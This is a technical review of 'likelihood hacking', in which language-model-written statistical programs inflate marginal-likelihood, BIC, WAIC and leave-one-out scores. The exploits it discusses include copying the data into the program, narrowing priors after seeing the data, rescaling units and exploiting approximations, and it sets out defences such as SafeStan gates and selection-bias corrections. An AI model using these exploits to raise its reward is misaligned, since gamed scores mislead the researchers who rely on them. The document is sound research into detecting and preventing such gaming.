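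*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) provides some evidence on what such a judge might miss. It tested language models on 517 simulated coding sessions, 249 of which contained no exploits. GPT-5.2 did best, but its macro F1 score was only 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 counts false alarms as well as misses, so these scores are not the share of exploits caught. Models had more trouble with exploits that depended on what the code meant than with those visible in its syntax.

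These sessions averaged 26 turns and the models had no list of exploits to look for, so the task was probably harder than judging a short program against one definition. But comparison could help here too. In the coin experiment, the language model wrote 160 programs for each prompt, and a judge could compare many of them. Nobody seems to have tried this for likelihood hacking.

### Eleven faulty programs

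The best evidence that the gates reduce likelihood hacking comes from the enumeration test. In three coin-flip runs with a gate, none of the 638 sampled programs failed the test, compared with 11 of 961 in the six runs without a gate.

Programs from the same run are not independent draws. They come from the same model at successive stages of training, so an exploit that appears once in a run may well appear several times. There were also only nine runs, selected from a larger set. If the programs were independent and the gates made no difference, the chance of all 11 failures falling in the ungated runs would be about 0.4%. But if the failures came from, say, three of the six ungated runs, chance alone would leave all three gated runs without failures 24% of the time.

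The evidence for the SafeStan-based gate is weaker than the total of 638 programs implies, because the gate accounts for only 218 of them and the judge accounts for the other 420. At the ungated failure rate of 1.1%, a sample of 218 programs would contain no failures about 8% of the time.

The gates may also have had little to suppress. A rate of 1.1% would mean about 110 offenders among the 9,600 programs in the judge's run, but the judge flagged only five. Although it may have missed many, the enumeration test found none in its sample from that run, so there were probably few. Penalizing five programs could hardly have affected the model's training much. In the SafeStan run, some offenders may have been among the 250 or so programs that failed translation, and so been removed by the translator rather than the gate.

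The abstract of the published paper states that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure". The main text concludes more cautiously that the gates would likely suppress the known exploits if used where likelihood hacking emerges. Judging from the rules, the cautious version seems right to me, since the gates ban the constructs involved, but the training runs add little evidence for it.

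### The cost in ordinary models

The rules exclude some good models. To measure how many, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources, including textbook examples, conference talks and a benchmark collection. They asked a language model to rewrite each one for SafeStan without changing its meaning, then ran the original and rewritten versions to confirm that the results matched. Of the 1,163 models, 315 needed no changes and 406 needed minor ones, so 62% were compatible.

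That figure depends on the mix of sources. One statistician's case studies supplied 302 of the models, and 88% of those were compatible, compared with 53% of the rest.

Some of the minor changes may also weaken the protection. SafeStan does not let a program read the data before observing them, but the instructions to the language model included a worked example that avoided this restriction by supplying a second, unprotected copy of the data. A program could use such a copy to set θ to the average of the flips, which is one of the exploits the rules are meant to prevent. The study does not report how many of the 406 rewrites used a copy. In training, researchers can prevent this by specifying the inputs themselves.

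Flat priors were the most common obstacle, blocking 164 models. Another 40 needed a mixture of distributions, which Stan programmers normally write with `target +=`. Karwowski and colleagues project that replacing the flat priors with wide proper ones and adding a built-in mixture operator would raise compatibility to 79.5%. Unlike the mixture operator, the new priors would change the models, and the width of those priors would affect the marginal likelihood.

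Most of the other excluded models calculate a proper probability in a way that the checker cannot recognise. In a hidden Markov model, for example, the data depend on a sequence of unseen states. The program sums over all the possible sequences and adds the result to the score with `target +=`. If the programmer has done the sum correctly, the total mass is one, but SafeStan still rejects the program because it uses a banned command. The same problem affects many models of animal populations, where researchers may fail to spot an animal that is present, and some survival models, where a patient may leave the study before the event of interest occurs. Built-in versions of these calculations could make many of these models acceptable to SafeStan, but the language's designers would have more code to verify.

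Karwowski and colleagues accept that the rules are too strict for a trustworthy modeller. They defend the rules for AI systems under pressure to raise a score, because those systems could exploit any exception.

### What the checks leave open

SafePyMC can never be complete, because Python lets a running program alter almost any object, including the internals of a PyMC model. The stronger checker, SafeStan, uses Stan because it gives programs much less freedom. However, the theorem applies to an idealised language with exact real numbers, while SafeStan is a prototype for Stan, a much larger language. The gate in the coin-flip run relied mainly on pattern matching, so that run tested only a rough version of the rules that the theorem covers.

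A program that defines a proper probability model can still get a wrong score from the software that evaluates it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a calculation that overflows can return a value unrelated to the model. Most models also have no exact formula for the marginal likelihood, so software has to approximate it, and a program could be written to make that approximation too high. Karwowski and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

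The approximation can affect a model's weight even when nobody is exploiting it. In *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, Xu (2026) wrote one proper model in two mathematically equivalent ways, and a common approximation gave one version 6.1 times the weight of the other.

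## Marginal likelihoods that mislead although the model is proper

A program can have a total mass of one and still earn a perfect score by repeating the data:

```
with pm.Model():
    theta = pm.Uniform("theta", 0, 1)
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=[1, 1, 0], observed=[1, 1, 0])
```

The last line makes the first two flips certain to be heads and the third certain to be tails, so the score is 0 nats, compared with −2.48 for the honest program. But the flips don't depend on θ, so its posterior is the same uniform distribution as its prior, and the data don't change the program's prediction for a fourth flip.

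### Copying the data

MacKay's argument for the marginal likelihood favours models that cover few datasets, and this program covers only one. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* includes such a model in its sketch of the same argument, as a spike on the observed dataset labelled "overfit". The argument works when someone chooses the model without looking at the data. Someone who picked one of the eight hard-coded programs before the flips would usually be wrong, but a language model with the flips in its prompt can pick the right one every time.

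With continuous data, the log marginal likelihood can rise above zero without limit. A program can center a narrow normal distribution on each recorded value, and each halving of the standard deviation then adds 0.69 nats per data point. Information criteria don't automatically prevent this, because they don't count constants typed into the code as fitted parameters.

The simplest defence is to withhold the data from the proposer. In Large Language Bayes, Domke gives the language model a description of the problem and the names and types of the variables, but passes the recorded values only to the software that fits the models. The formal protocol of Karwowski and colleagues instead scores programs on data that the language model has not seen, but their coin experiment used neither defence.

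### Priors that already contain the answer

A narrowed prior is harder to object to than the hard-coded program, which few modellers would accept as a scientific model. Suppose the proposer has seen the flips 1, 1, 0 and replaces the uniform prior from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior from 0.5 to 0.8. The score rises from −2.48 to −1.96, above the fair coin's −2.08. The new range looks like a reasonable belief that the coin leans towards heads, and a reader cannot tell from the code whether that belief came from knowledge of the coin or from the flips.

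The gain comes from the Occam factor, the penalty for flexibility. When the data settle a parameter fairly well, a rough formula is

marginal likelihood ≈ best fit × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

A prior that is already as narrow as the posterior therefore carries almost no penalty. For the coin, the gain from such a prior is at most 0.57 nats, because three flips give little information about θ. Larger models allow larger gains. If the data narrow a parameter to a hundredth of its prior range, the penalty is 4.6 nats, or 23 nats for five such parameters. A proposer that has seen the data can avoid nearly all of that penalty by writing five narrow priors that look plausible. BoxLM did this on a small scale with the dugongs, although nobody had trained it to raise the score.

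### Priors that are too wide

The same formula can also make the marginal likelihood misleadingly low. When a prior is already much wider than the posterior, widening it tenfold divides the marginal likelihood by ten, a loss of 2.3 nats, but hardly changes the posterior.

For example, an experiment might estimate an effect at 2.5 with a standard error of 1. One model fixes the effect at zero. The other gives it a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation that the modeller has to choose.

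| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of the effect | Which model the marginal likelihood favours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | Non-zero effect, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 2.50 | Zero effect, by 4.4 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | Zero effect, by 44 to 1 |

These three priors are interchangeable for estimating the effect. A conventional significance test, which uses no prior, gives a p-value of 0.012 and rejects zero. Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957, in *A Statistical Paradox*. He showed that, with the prior fixed, a result at the same level of significance can strongly support the zero-effect model if the sample is large enough. Maurice Bartlett replied in the same journal that year that the answer also depends on the width of the prior. In this example only the ratio of the prior's width to the standard error matters, so a hundred times more data has the same effect as a prior ten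 times wider. As the prior's width goes to infinity, the marginal likelihoods favor the zero-effect model whatever the data.

More Stan models could be made compatible with SafeStan by replacing their flat priors with very wide proper ones, a change that Karwowski and colleagues suggest software could make mechanically. The default width would then affect model comparisons. If one program has ten such parameters and a competitor has none, a default width of 1,000 instead of 100 lowers the first program's log marginal likelihood by 23 nats, which divides its weight by ten billion. The default is harmless only when every candidate contains the same wide-prior parameters, because the penalty then cancels. A regression with one extra predictor could lose to the version without it purely because of the default.

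A proposer can also exploit a mechanical default. If programs may state their own priors, a program gains about 2.3 nats of log marginal likelihood for each parameter whose prior it makes ten times narrower than the default, as long as the new prior still covers the values that fit. Fixing the widths from subject knowledge before anyone sees the data would prevent this. Reporting the score under several widths would at least show whether a ranking depends on them.

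### Units and the scale of the data

Converting lengths from metres to millimetres divides each probability density by 1,000, which lowers every proper model's log marginal likelihood by 6.9 nats per data point, or 187 nats for the 27 dugongs. The models' ranking stays the same as long as every program observes the same numbers.

A program can raise its score by transforming the data before observing them. Given lengths in millimetres, a program that first divides them by 1,000 gains 6.9 nats per animal without changing its predictions. Analysts often rescale an outcome to a standard deviation of one to help the fitting, which changes the score by the logarithm of the original standard deviation for each data point. Taking logarithms of the outcome adds log y for each value y, which is again 6.9 nats when y is 1,000. These steps are ordinary in a careful analysis, and a correction term can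 undo their effect on the score, but a scoring script that only reads each program's total will not apply it.

Karwowski and colleagues deal with this by fixing the scale in their definition of total mass. They use a sum over the possible values for discrete data and an ordinary integral on the scale supplied for real numbers. Under this definition, the program that divides by 1,000 has a total mass of 1,000 for each data point and counts as likelihood hacking, although it is a proper model of the rescaled lengths.

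Someone still has to declare the data type correctly. If a program may treat coin flips as real numbers, it can model each flip as an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The density at each recorded flip is about 199, so the log marginal likelihood of the three flips is 15.9 nats. Their joint density integrates to one over the real numbers, as it should, but its sum over the eight possible records is about 63 million.

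Rounding leaves a similar loophole in data that really are continuous. If an observer records lengths to the nearest centimetre, a density with a narrow spike at every whole centimetre is proper and scores far above a smooth curve of the same overall shape. It would also score well on new data, because those are rounded too. The loophole closes if each recorded value is scored by the probability of the interval that rounds to it. Karwowski and colleagues catalogued no exploit of this kind, and their coin programs could not have used it because the programs declared the flips as binary.

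### Explaining the data and predicting new data

Even with honestly chosen priors and fixed units, the marginal likelihood may not measure what the user wants to know. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi and colleagues argue that someone choosing a model for forecasting should ask how well the posterior will predict new data, not how well the prior predicted the data already observed.

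It is sometimes right to ask how well a model predicts the data under its prior. In the early twentieth century, astronomers had several explanations for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, including an unseen planet and a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity allowed very few orbits, and the observed one was among them, so it has a much higher marginal likelihood than its rivals. The aim here is to compare fixed theories, rather than how well each would forecast after its parameters were fitted to the data.

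The two questions can have different answers when a prior is vague but the data quickly correct it. The wide priors in the table above are an extreme case, since their predictions are nearly identical but their scores differ by 2.3 nats. A rival model with a narrower prior, centred on values that fit moderately well, can have a higher marginal likelihood and still predict worse. Lotfi and colleagues also show that tuning a prior to maximise the marginal likelihood can make it so narrow that it excludes the best solution. In their view, a score that evaluates priors should be sensitive to them, and the mistake is to use it for something else.

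Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood. It uses some of the data to update the prior and scores only the predictions for the rest. This removes most of the cost of a wide prior, because that cost falls on the first few predictions. For the coin, conditioning on the first flip leaves

| Model | Full score for 1, 1, 0 | Score for the last two flips, given the first |
|---|---|---|
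| Fair coin | −2.08 | −1.39 |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 1 | −2.48 | −1.79 |
| Uniform prior from 0.5 to 0.8 | −1.96 | −1.53 |
| Hard-coded 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With conditioning, the narrowed prior loses about half its advantage over the honest prior and again scores below the fair coin. The hard-coded program still has a perfect score, so conditioning helps with badly chosen priors but not with programs that copy the data.

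Defenders of the marginal likelihood can cite its successes, many of which Lotfi and colleagues accept. It is the standard way to tune Gaussian processes, a family of flexible curve-fitting models, and often works better than cross-validation for this purpose. It can also recover a constraint, such as the true number of dimensions in a dataset, whereas choosing by best fit always favours the more flexible option.

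The most striking evidence that a higher marginal likelihood can go with worse predictions comes from neural networks. No one can compute the exact marginal likelihood of such a network, so the comparison relied on an approximation that Lotfi and colleagues themselves criticise for this use. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the approximation. These experiments also do not show how often the ranking goes wrong for the small models that language models usually write.

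### One model written in two ways

Approximation matters for small models as well. Xu studied it with a textbook dataset on the effect of coaching on test scores in eight schools. The model says that the true effects θ₁ to θ₈ vary around an average μ with a spread τ, and that each school's measured effect is a noisy reading of its true one. A programmer can write the variation between schools in two forms:

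```
centred:      theta[j] ~ normal(mu, tau)
non-centred:  z[j] ~ normal(0, 1);  theta[j] = mu + tau * z[j]
```

Both programs describe the same model. Xu checked this at 200,000 points and found no difference beyond rounding error, so the two programs have the same marginal likelihood, −31.31 on the log scale. A common approximation nevertheless gave −33.41 for the centred program and −31.61 for the other. This gap of 1.8 nats accounts for the sixfold difference in weight mentioned earlier.

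The approximation is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The software fits a simple distribution q to the posterior, draws values of the unknowns from q, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the model's density to q's density. The bound falls below the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, so it is looser when q fits poorly. In this case q consisted of independent normal distributions.

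The posterior of the centred program is shaped like a funnel. When τ is small, all eight effects must lie close to μ, and when τ is large they can spread out. No set of independent normal distributions fits both the narrow and wide parts. In the non-centred program, the unknowns are z₁ to z₈, whose spread depends much less on τ, so the fit is better. When the data are precise, the centred program has the better fit, because the measurements determine each θ whatever τ is, and the z values must change with τ to keep θ the same.

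Averaging more draws inside the logarithm tightens the bound, but slowly, because a few draws from the badly fitted region dominate the average. Domke's procedure uses a better q, a single normal distribution with the means and covariances of the MCMC draws. This distribution can represent correlations between unknowns, but not a funnel.

| Model | Form of q | Draws averaged | Weight of the non-centred program, with the centred one as 1 |
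|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | Independent normals | 1 | 6.1 |
| Eight schools | Independent normals | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Eight schools | Domke's procedure | 20 | 1.9 |
| Eight schools | Domke's procedure | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 64 groups, simulated data | Independent normals | 1 | 31.9 |
| 64 groups, simulated data | Domke's procedure | 20 | 8.9 |
| Eight groups, Poisson counts | Independent normals | 1 | 0.41 |

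The largest ratio, 31.9, comes from the cruder approximation, not from the procedure Domke published. A ninefold error is still large, and the last row shows that always preferring one form would not correct the problem.

These errors can change a ranking. Xu compared the eight-schools model with nine simpler models whose marginal likelihoods have exact formulas. With independent normals and 2,000 draws, the centred program scored below eight of them, although its true marginal likelihood is higher than theirs. The shortfall was 0.81 nats, and Domke's procedure reduces it to 0.26 for the same number of draws. Simple models tend to have tight bounds, so in cases like this one the error favours them over models with more structure. Domke had already shown that a shortfall common to every model cancels out, so only the variation between models matters. A twofold error in a weight matters when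 the programs' marginal likelihoods are close, but not when one program leads by many nats, as in Domke's polling example.

To see which form language models write, Xu asked six of them for programs in NumPyro, another modelling library. Each wrote 20 programs for each of three problems, 360 in total. Of the 328 that clearly used one form or the other, 71% were centred, but the share varied widely between language models. GPT-4o mini wrote only centred programs, Claude Opus 5 wrote only non-centred ones, and GPT-5.5 split almost evenly. The same hypothesis could therefore get a different weight depending on which language model wrote the program, and with GPT-5.5 the weight could change from one run to the next. Xu classified these programs but did not run them through Large Language Bayes, so the survey does not show how often a finished analysis comes out wrong. The prompts also lacked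 the worked examples that Domke used.

Xu tried to detect equivalent programs by comparing the data they simulate, but the test could not reliably tell a normal distribution from one with slightly heavier tails. It could therefore merge models that really differ and destroy a legitimate comparison. The repair that worked takes a single program, rewrites it in the other form using a fixed template, checks numerically that the two versions agree, and scores the model by the higher of the two bounds. Since both are lower bounds on the same number, the higher one is still a lower bound. This raised the centred program's score to within 0.015 nats of the truth and restored the correct ranking of all eight competitors. The template covers only models built like the eight-schools one, and other programs keep their old scores.

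### Stacking when no candidate is true

Weighting by marginal likelihood assumes that one of the candidates is the true model. As data accumulate, the weight settles on the candidate closest to the truth, even if a blend would predict better. Suppose the only candidates are two coins, one with a fixed 0.9 probability of heads and the other with 0.1, and 100 flips produce 51 heads. The two likelihoods differ by a factor of 81, so the first coin gets 99% of the weight and the average predicts heads with a probability of 0.89, although only 51% of the flips were heads.

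Stacking chooses the weights by how well the blend predicts. It takes every model's leave-one-out probability for each data point and finds the weights w that maximise

Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other data, model k) ]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, but they are not the probabilities that the models are true. For the two coins, the best weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and the blend predicts heads with probability 0.51.

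Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, applied this to programs written by a language model. ("M-open" means that the true model is not among the candidates.) They generated 250 programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' expected annual losses from wildfires, from inland floods and from hurricanes. Each task had 20 training counties and 10 test counties. In every task, marginal-likelihood weighting gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight. Stacking divided nearly all the weight between two programs, with the larger share ranging from 59% to 76%.

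The predictions did not improve. The held-out scores under the two schemes were −5.98 and −6.00 for hurricanes, −177.92 and −177.90 for wildfires, and −370.34 under both for floods. Bhide and colleagues argue that the wider spread of weights represents the uncertainty more faithfully, but this is hard to check when the forecasts are the same. The two flood programs that split the weight 59 to 41 without changing the score to three decimal places may also be near-copies of each other, since the filter removed only duplicates with the same code.

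Stacking also has some of the same problems as the marginal likelihood. Xu notes that weights based on prediction don't require estimating the evidence, but Bhide and colleagues had to approximate each left-out prediction with a type of lower bound that depends on how a programmer writes the model. They also added a penalty that pulls the weights towards those based on the marginal likelihood. A proposer that has seen the data can also defeat the leave-one-out step. The hard-coded coin program still contains the flip that the software has left out, so it predicts every flip perfectly and gets all the weight.

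### What a trained proposer could exploit

Most of these faults have appeared without anyone training a language model to produce them. Experiments have so far barely tested whether language models would exploit them deliberately or under the pressure of a reward. The closest test is the run in which GPT-5.2 judged the coin programs. GPT-5.2 had a separate label for programs that game the reward while keeping a proper distribution, and it applied that label to none of the 9,203 programs it examined. Karwowski and colleagues did not measure how reliably it would recognise such a program.

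The rewards may explain the absence of copying better than any property of proper models does. Copying the flips raises the coin program's score by 2.5 nats, while a bonus term could take the reward to its cap of 20, so bonus terms were the more rewarding exploit while they were available. A checker that bans them leaves copying as the best remaining way to raise the score on this task, but the gated runs lasted only 12 steps, which is little time for a model to find it.

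The software's method of approximating the marginal likelihood can also inflate it. Suppose the software evaluates the coin program at θ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, adds up the results and multiplies by the spacing. A program could then give θ a normal prior centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The prior is proper, but the software would treat the prior's narrow peak as if it were 0.1 wide and report a probability of 5.9 for the record 1, 1, 0. The sequential Monte Carlo method in the coin experiment avoids this error because it draws its first values of θ from the prior.

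Random error is harder to prevent by design. Standard sequential Monte Carlo estimates the marginal likelihood correctly on average, so an estimate has at most a one in 20 chance of being at least 20 times too high. For simple coin models, the chance will be far smaller. But with harder models and 160 programs per prompt, a few estimates could be several nats too high by chance, and a system that keeps only the top score would select them.

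Lower bounds are safer in one respect, because apart from random error they cannot exceed the true marginal likelihood. But a language model trained on them could still learn to write models in the form that the software approximates best, and to avoid structures that it approximates badly. Even if all its programs were proper, the reward would steer it away from hierarchical models for reasons unrelated to the data.

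## Information criteria when the search is not counted

The two best-known information criteria, AIC and BIC, measure a model's flexibility by counting its fitted parameters, k. On the scale that software usually prints, where lower is better, they are

AIC = −2 log p(data | best-fitting θ) + 2k

BIC = −2 log p(data | best-fitting θ) + k log n

where n is the number of data points. For the flips 1, 1, 0, the coin with a fitted bias has an AIC of 3.82 + 2 = 5.82 and a BIC of 3.82 + log 3 = 4.92. The hard-coded program has no fitted parameters, so it scores 0 on both.

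### What the penalties assume

AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. Fitting a parameter improves the fit to the observed data by half a nat on average and worsens the fit to new data by the same amount, so AIC applies a penalty of one nat per parameter, or two points on the AIC scale. This penalty is correct for linear regression with normal noise of known size, and roughly correct for many other models when there is plenty of data. Gelman and colleagues point out that it is too large for models with informative priors or a hierarchical structure, which overfit less than their parameter count suggests. BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's when there are eight or more data points.

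WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, has the same aim as AIC but measures flexibility from the posterior. Its penalty is the posterior variance of each data point's log-probability, summed over the data. A parameter adds about 1 to the penalty if the data alone determine it and about 0 if the prior does. The coin's bias adds 0.77. In the eight-schools model, the eight school effects together add only about 1, because the model pulls them almost all the way to a common mean. WAIC needs data that divide into separate points, and time series, maps and networks are hard to divide this way.

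PSIS-LOO approximates leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting the model for every data point. To leave out the final 0 in the coin record, the software weights each posterior draw of θ by 1/(1 − θ), which cancels that flip's influence. The weighted prediction for the 0 is 1/4, the same as after refitting. However, draws with θ close to 1 get very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the average. PSIS-LOO therefore smooths the largest weights with a fitted curve. If the curve's shape parameter, k̂, is above 0.7, the estimate for that point is unreliable.

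*REFINESTAT* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) uses PSIS-LOO to choose among PyMC programs that small language models write. A program must pass at least five of seven checks, and only one of these is k̂, which tests whether the PSIS-LOO score is reliable. A program can therefore fail that check and still be selected on its score.

| Coin program (lower is better) | AIC | BIC | WAIC | Leave-one-out, × −2 |
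|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Fitted bias | 5.82 | 4.92 | 5.42 | 5.55 |
| Bias typed in as 2/3 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Flips typed in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Flexibility that escapes the count

The software chooses θ in one of the table's second and third programs, and the proposer makes the same choice from the same data in the other. Only the software's choice is penalized. An AI system that has seen the data can also improve the fit without adding to k by choosing a cut-off between "young" and "old", a logarithm instead of a square root, or the range within which a parameter may vary.

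*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that uses BIC as its reward. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes models of how people plan, learn and remember, and is given earlier high-scoring models as examples. Each run produces 200 candidates. DisCo fits their parameters to the first half of each person's trials and computes BIC on the second half. For a word-recognition task, its best revision of the standard two-parameter model passes one parameter through an S-shaped function. This changes which behaviour the model can describe, but the model still has two parameters, so its BIC penalty stays the same.

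DisCo normally rejects models that use information unavailable at the time of the choice, and prunes redundant parameters. In a planning task, five runs that started from a simple learning model had a mean BIC of 221 with both safeguards and 158 without them. One of the runs without them reached 37. To score that low, a model must give the choices people actually made an average probability of at least 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kwon and colleagues do not trace the cause, but some candidate models first raised the value of the option a person had picked, then computed the probability of picking it. This is a form of likelihood hacking, and it adds at most one parameter, which raises BIC by about 5 points. It works just as well on new participants, whose data supplied the final scores. Removing the safeguards does not always lead to this, since five runs without them that started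 from a more elaborate model had a mean BIC of 225.

BIC can also miss flexibility in a model that breaks no rules. Kwon and colleagues compared DisCo with GeCCo, an earlier system described in *Generating Computational Cognitive models using Large Language Models* (2025). GeCCo's models of the recognition task shifted their decision threshold after each response. When the models were fitted and scored on the same trials, GeCCo's had the better mean BIC, 77 against 90. When they were fitted to the first half of the trials and scored on the second, GeCCo's had a mean of 838 against DisCo's 56. Guessing at random would score about 69. The second comparison favours DisCo, which had searched under the split-half rule when GeCCo had not, but that alone doesn't explain a score so much worse than guessing. BIC's parameter penalty fell far short of accounting for the flexibility of GeCCo's models.

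In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed measuring the flexibility of the whole procedure that produces a model. His generalised degrees of freedom are calculated by changing each outcome slightly and rerunning everything, including the choice of model. The total is the sum of how far each fitted value moves relative to the change in its own outcome. For an ordinary regression with k coefficients, the total is k. A proposer that copies the data has one degree of freedom for every data point. Ye's definition is for continuous outcomes, but counting three degrees of freedom for the three typed-in flips would raise their AIC from 0 to 6, which is worse than either honest coin.

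The measure also accounts for searching. Suppose an analyst tries 100 uncorrelated predictors, all unrelated to the outcome, and adds the one that fits best. AIC penalizes one added coefficient, but with normal noise of known size the procedure has about 7.7 degrees of freedom. With 1,000 data points, adding the useless predictor would improve AIC in practically every such search and BIC in 58% of them. Measuring the degrees of freedom of a language model's search is slow, because each small change to the data requires a new search. A DisCo run takes one to two hours, and its results vary even when the data stay the same.

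### Charging for the formula itself

Symbolic regression, which searches for equations that fit data, has long had the same problem, since an equation can become more elaborate without gaining a parameter. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) includes BIC in the score of each candidate formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) also penalizes the formula's structure. The description length is the number of nats needed to encode the formula and then the data using the formula. Encoding seven symbols of four kinds takes 7 log 4, or 9.7 nats. Each whole number adds its logarithm, and each fitted constant adds more the more precisely it is stated.

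Typing 2/3 into the coin program then adds log 2 + log 3, or 1.79 nats, to its description length, which is more than the 0.17 nats it gains over the fair coin. Specifying the three flips takes three binary choices, or 2.08 nats, exactly what the hard-coded program gains over the fair coin. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) applies the idea to a system that has a language model propose equations and uses a separate description-length score to choose among them.

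The penalty for a formula's complexity depends on which symbols are available. If the list includes the tangent function, tan(x) gets a smaller penalty than sin(x)/cos(x), so someone who picks the list after seeing the data makes another choice that the score does not account for. A short formula can also be scientifically implausible. When Desmond searched for the energy function behind the early universe's expansion, with only three numbers as data, the best-scoring formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). Because it was unlikely to follow from a sensible physical theory, Desmond switched to a prior learned from published theories, which gave more reasonable formulas. The score also does not account for changing the prior in response to a result.

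### The best of many

Even if a criterion measures each model's flexibility correctly, its scores contain random error, so choosing the best score favours models whose error happened to improve their score. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best score beats the average by about 1.5 standard errors with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

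If each score has a standard error of 10 nats, the best of 100 equally good candidates will look 25 nats better than it is, on average. By comparison, Gelman and colleagues calculate that a model that correctly gives each of 1,000 voters a 60% chance of supporting one party or the other scores about 20 nats better than a model that gives every voter a 50% chance.

Models scored on the same data usually share much of their error. The shared part raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the errors of every two candidates have correlation ρ, the winner's expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

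| Equally good candidates | Winner's excess in standard errors, independent errors | In nats, if the standard error is 10 | In nats, if the errors also have a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 10.2 |

Errors of this size occur in practice. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote PyMC models of which coin-flip sequences people find more random, then designed and ran experiments to test them. On about 11,000 judgements, the best model's leave-one-out score was 28 nats above the runner-up's, with a standard error of 9.3 on the difference. A lead of three standard errors would be convincing if only these two models had been tried, but the luckiest of about 500 equally good models would typically lead a fixed rival by that much. The best model led the best of the four models adapted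 from the literature by 130 nats, or nearly seven standard errors, which is too much for selection to explain. Prystawski and colleagues also refitted the winning models to data the agents had not used to develop them, and found similar results.

Smaller leads deserve more suspicion. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) compares statistical models of people's choices, specified by several language models under five experimental set-ups. Claude 4 Opus specified the model with the lowest BIC, 2,000.07, but one from Mistral's Le Chat came within 7 points (3.4 nats). With that many models compared, the order of the top few could easily be due to chance.

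Selection can also make useless predictors look valuable. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman generated 100 rows of pure noise, with 50 predictors and one outcome. A regression on all 50 predictors explained half of the variance, but the overall test was not significant (p = 0.53). He then reran the regression with only the 15 predictors whose p-values were below 0.25. This second regression explained 36% of the variance with an overall p-value of 0.0005, and six predictors were individually significant at the 5% level.

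Freedman used significance tests, but his figures are enough to calculate AIC and BIC. Compared with a model that has no predictors, AIC is 31 points worse for the model with all 50 predictors and 15 points better for the model with only the 15 kept after the first regression. AIC's penalty covers those 15 coefficients but not the 35 that the first regression eliminated. BIC has a heavier penalty and is 24 points worse for the 15-predictor model than for the model with no predictors. BIC therefore gives some protection, but it can also fail when the final model is small and the search is large, as the search through 100 predictors showed.

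### Correcting the winner's score

Gelman and colleagues warn that information criteria and cross-validation correct for evaluating a model on the data used to fit it, but not for choosing the model by its score. The resulting bias is small when there are few candidate models and can be severe when there are very many. A second layer of cross-validation around the whole selection can estimate the bias, but the selection may still pick a poor model. They therefore prefer to use the criteria to understand models rather than to choose among them.

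McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, give an estimate that takes less computation because it uses only the scores already computed. They subtract a baseline model's leave-one-out score from each candidate's and estimate the spread of these differences from the upper half. Multiplying the spread by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws gives the lead the best of K candidates would be expected to have if none were truly better than the baseline. If the best candidate's actual lead is smaller, they treat the candidates as equivalent and recommend averaging or stacking them. In simulations with 100 data points and no real differences between the models, the formula closely matched the best candidate's average lead.

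The method also extends to forward search, which adds predictors to a regression one at a time and keeps the best addition at each step. The extended method subtracts 1.5 times the threshold from any step's gain that falls below the threshold, then adds up the corrected gains. The factor is greater than one because a model that does unusually well in leave-one-out cross-validation tends to do worse than average on new data. The choice of 1.5 is based on a single published example.

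McLatchie and Vehtari tested the correction on simulated data with 100 predictors, 15 of them relevant. The correction identified roughly the point at which more predictors stopped helping, although it underestimated the bias when there were only as many data points as predictors. On four real datasets, it led to models that predicted better than those with the highest uncorrected score. The corrected scores were still too optimistic on a heart-disease dataset, and they were too pessimistic on a sonar dataset. The correction takes seconds or minutes to compute, while a second layer of cross-validation can multiply the running time of a search that already takes hours.

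The correction assumes that the errors are independent, equally spread and roughly normal. McLatchie and Vehtari provide a check for extreme values, which needs at least 10 candidates. For correlated errors, they only suggest using a model that groups similar candidates.

### Searches that learn from their scores

Each step of forward search builds on the last winner, so its candidates also depend on earlier scores. The correction still works reasonably well because forward search tries every remaining predictor at each step, so the number of candidates is known and their errors are a fair sample of chance variation. A language model that has seen the data or the earlier scores can instead propose candidates that fit the noise.

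Suppose an AI system looks at how the 100 useless predictors correlate with the outcome and proposes a single model containing only the strongest. The model's fit overstates its predictive accuracy by 7.7 nats on average before AIC's one-nat penalty, the same amount as if the system had fitted a separate model for each predictor and chosen the best. But only one candidate is on record, so the order-statistics correction is zero.

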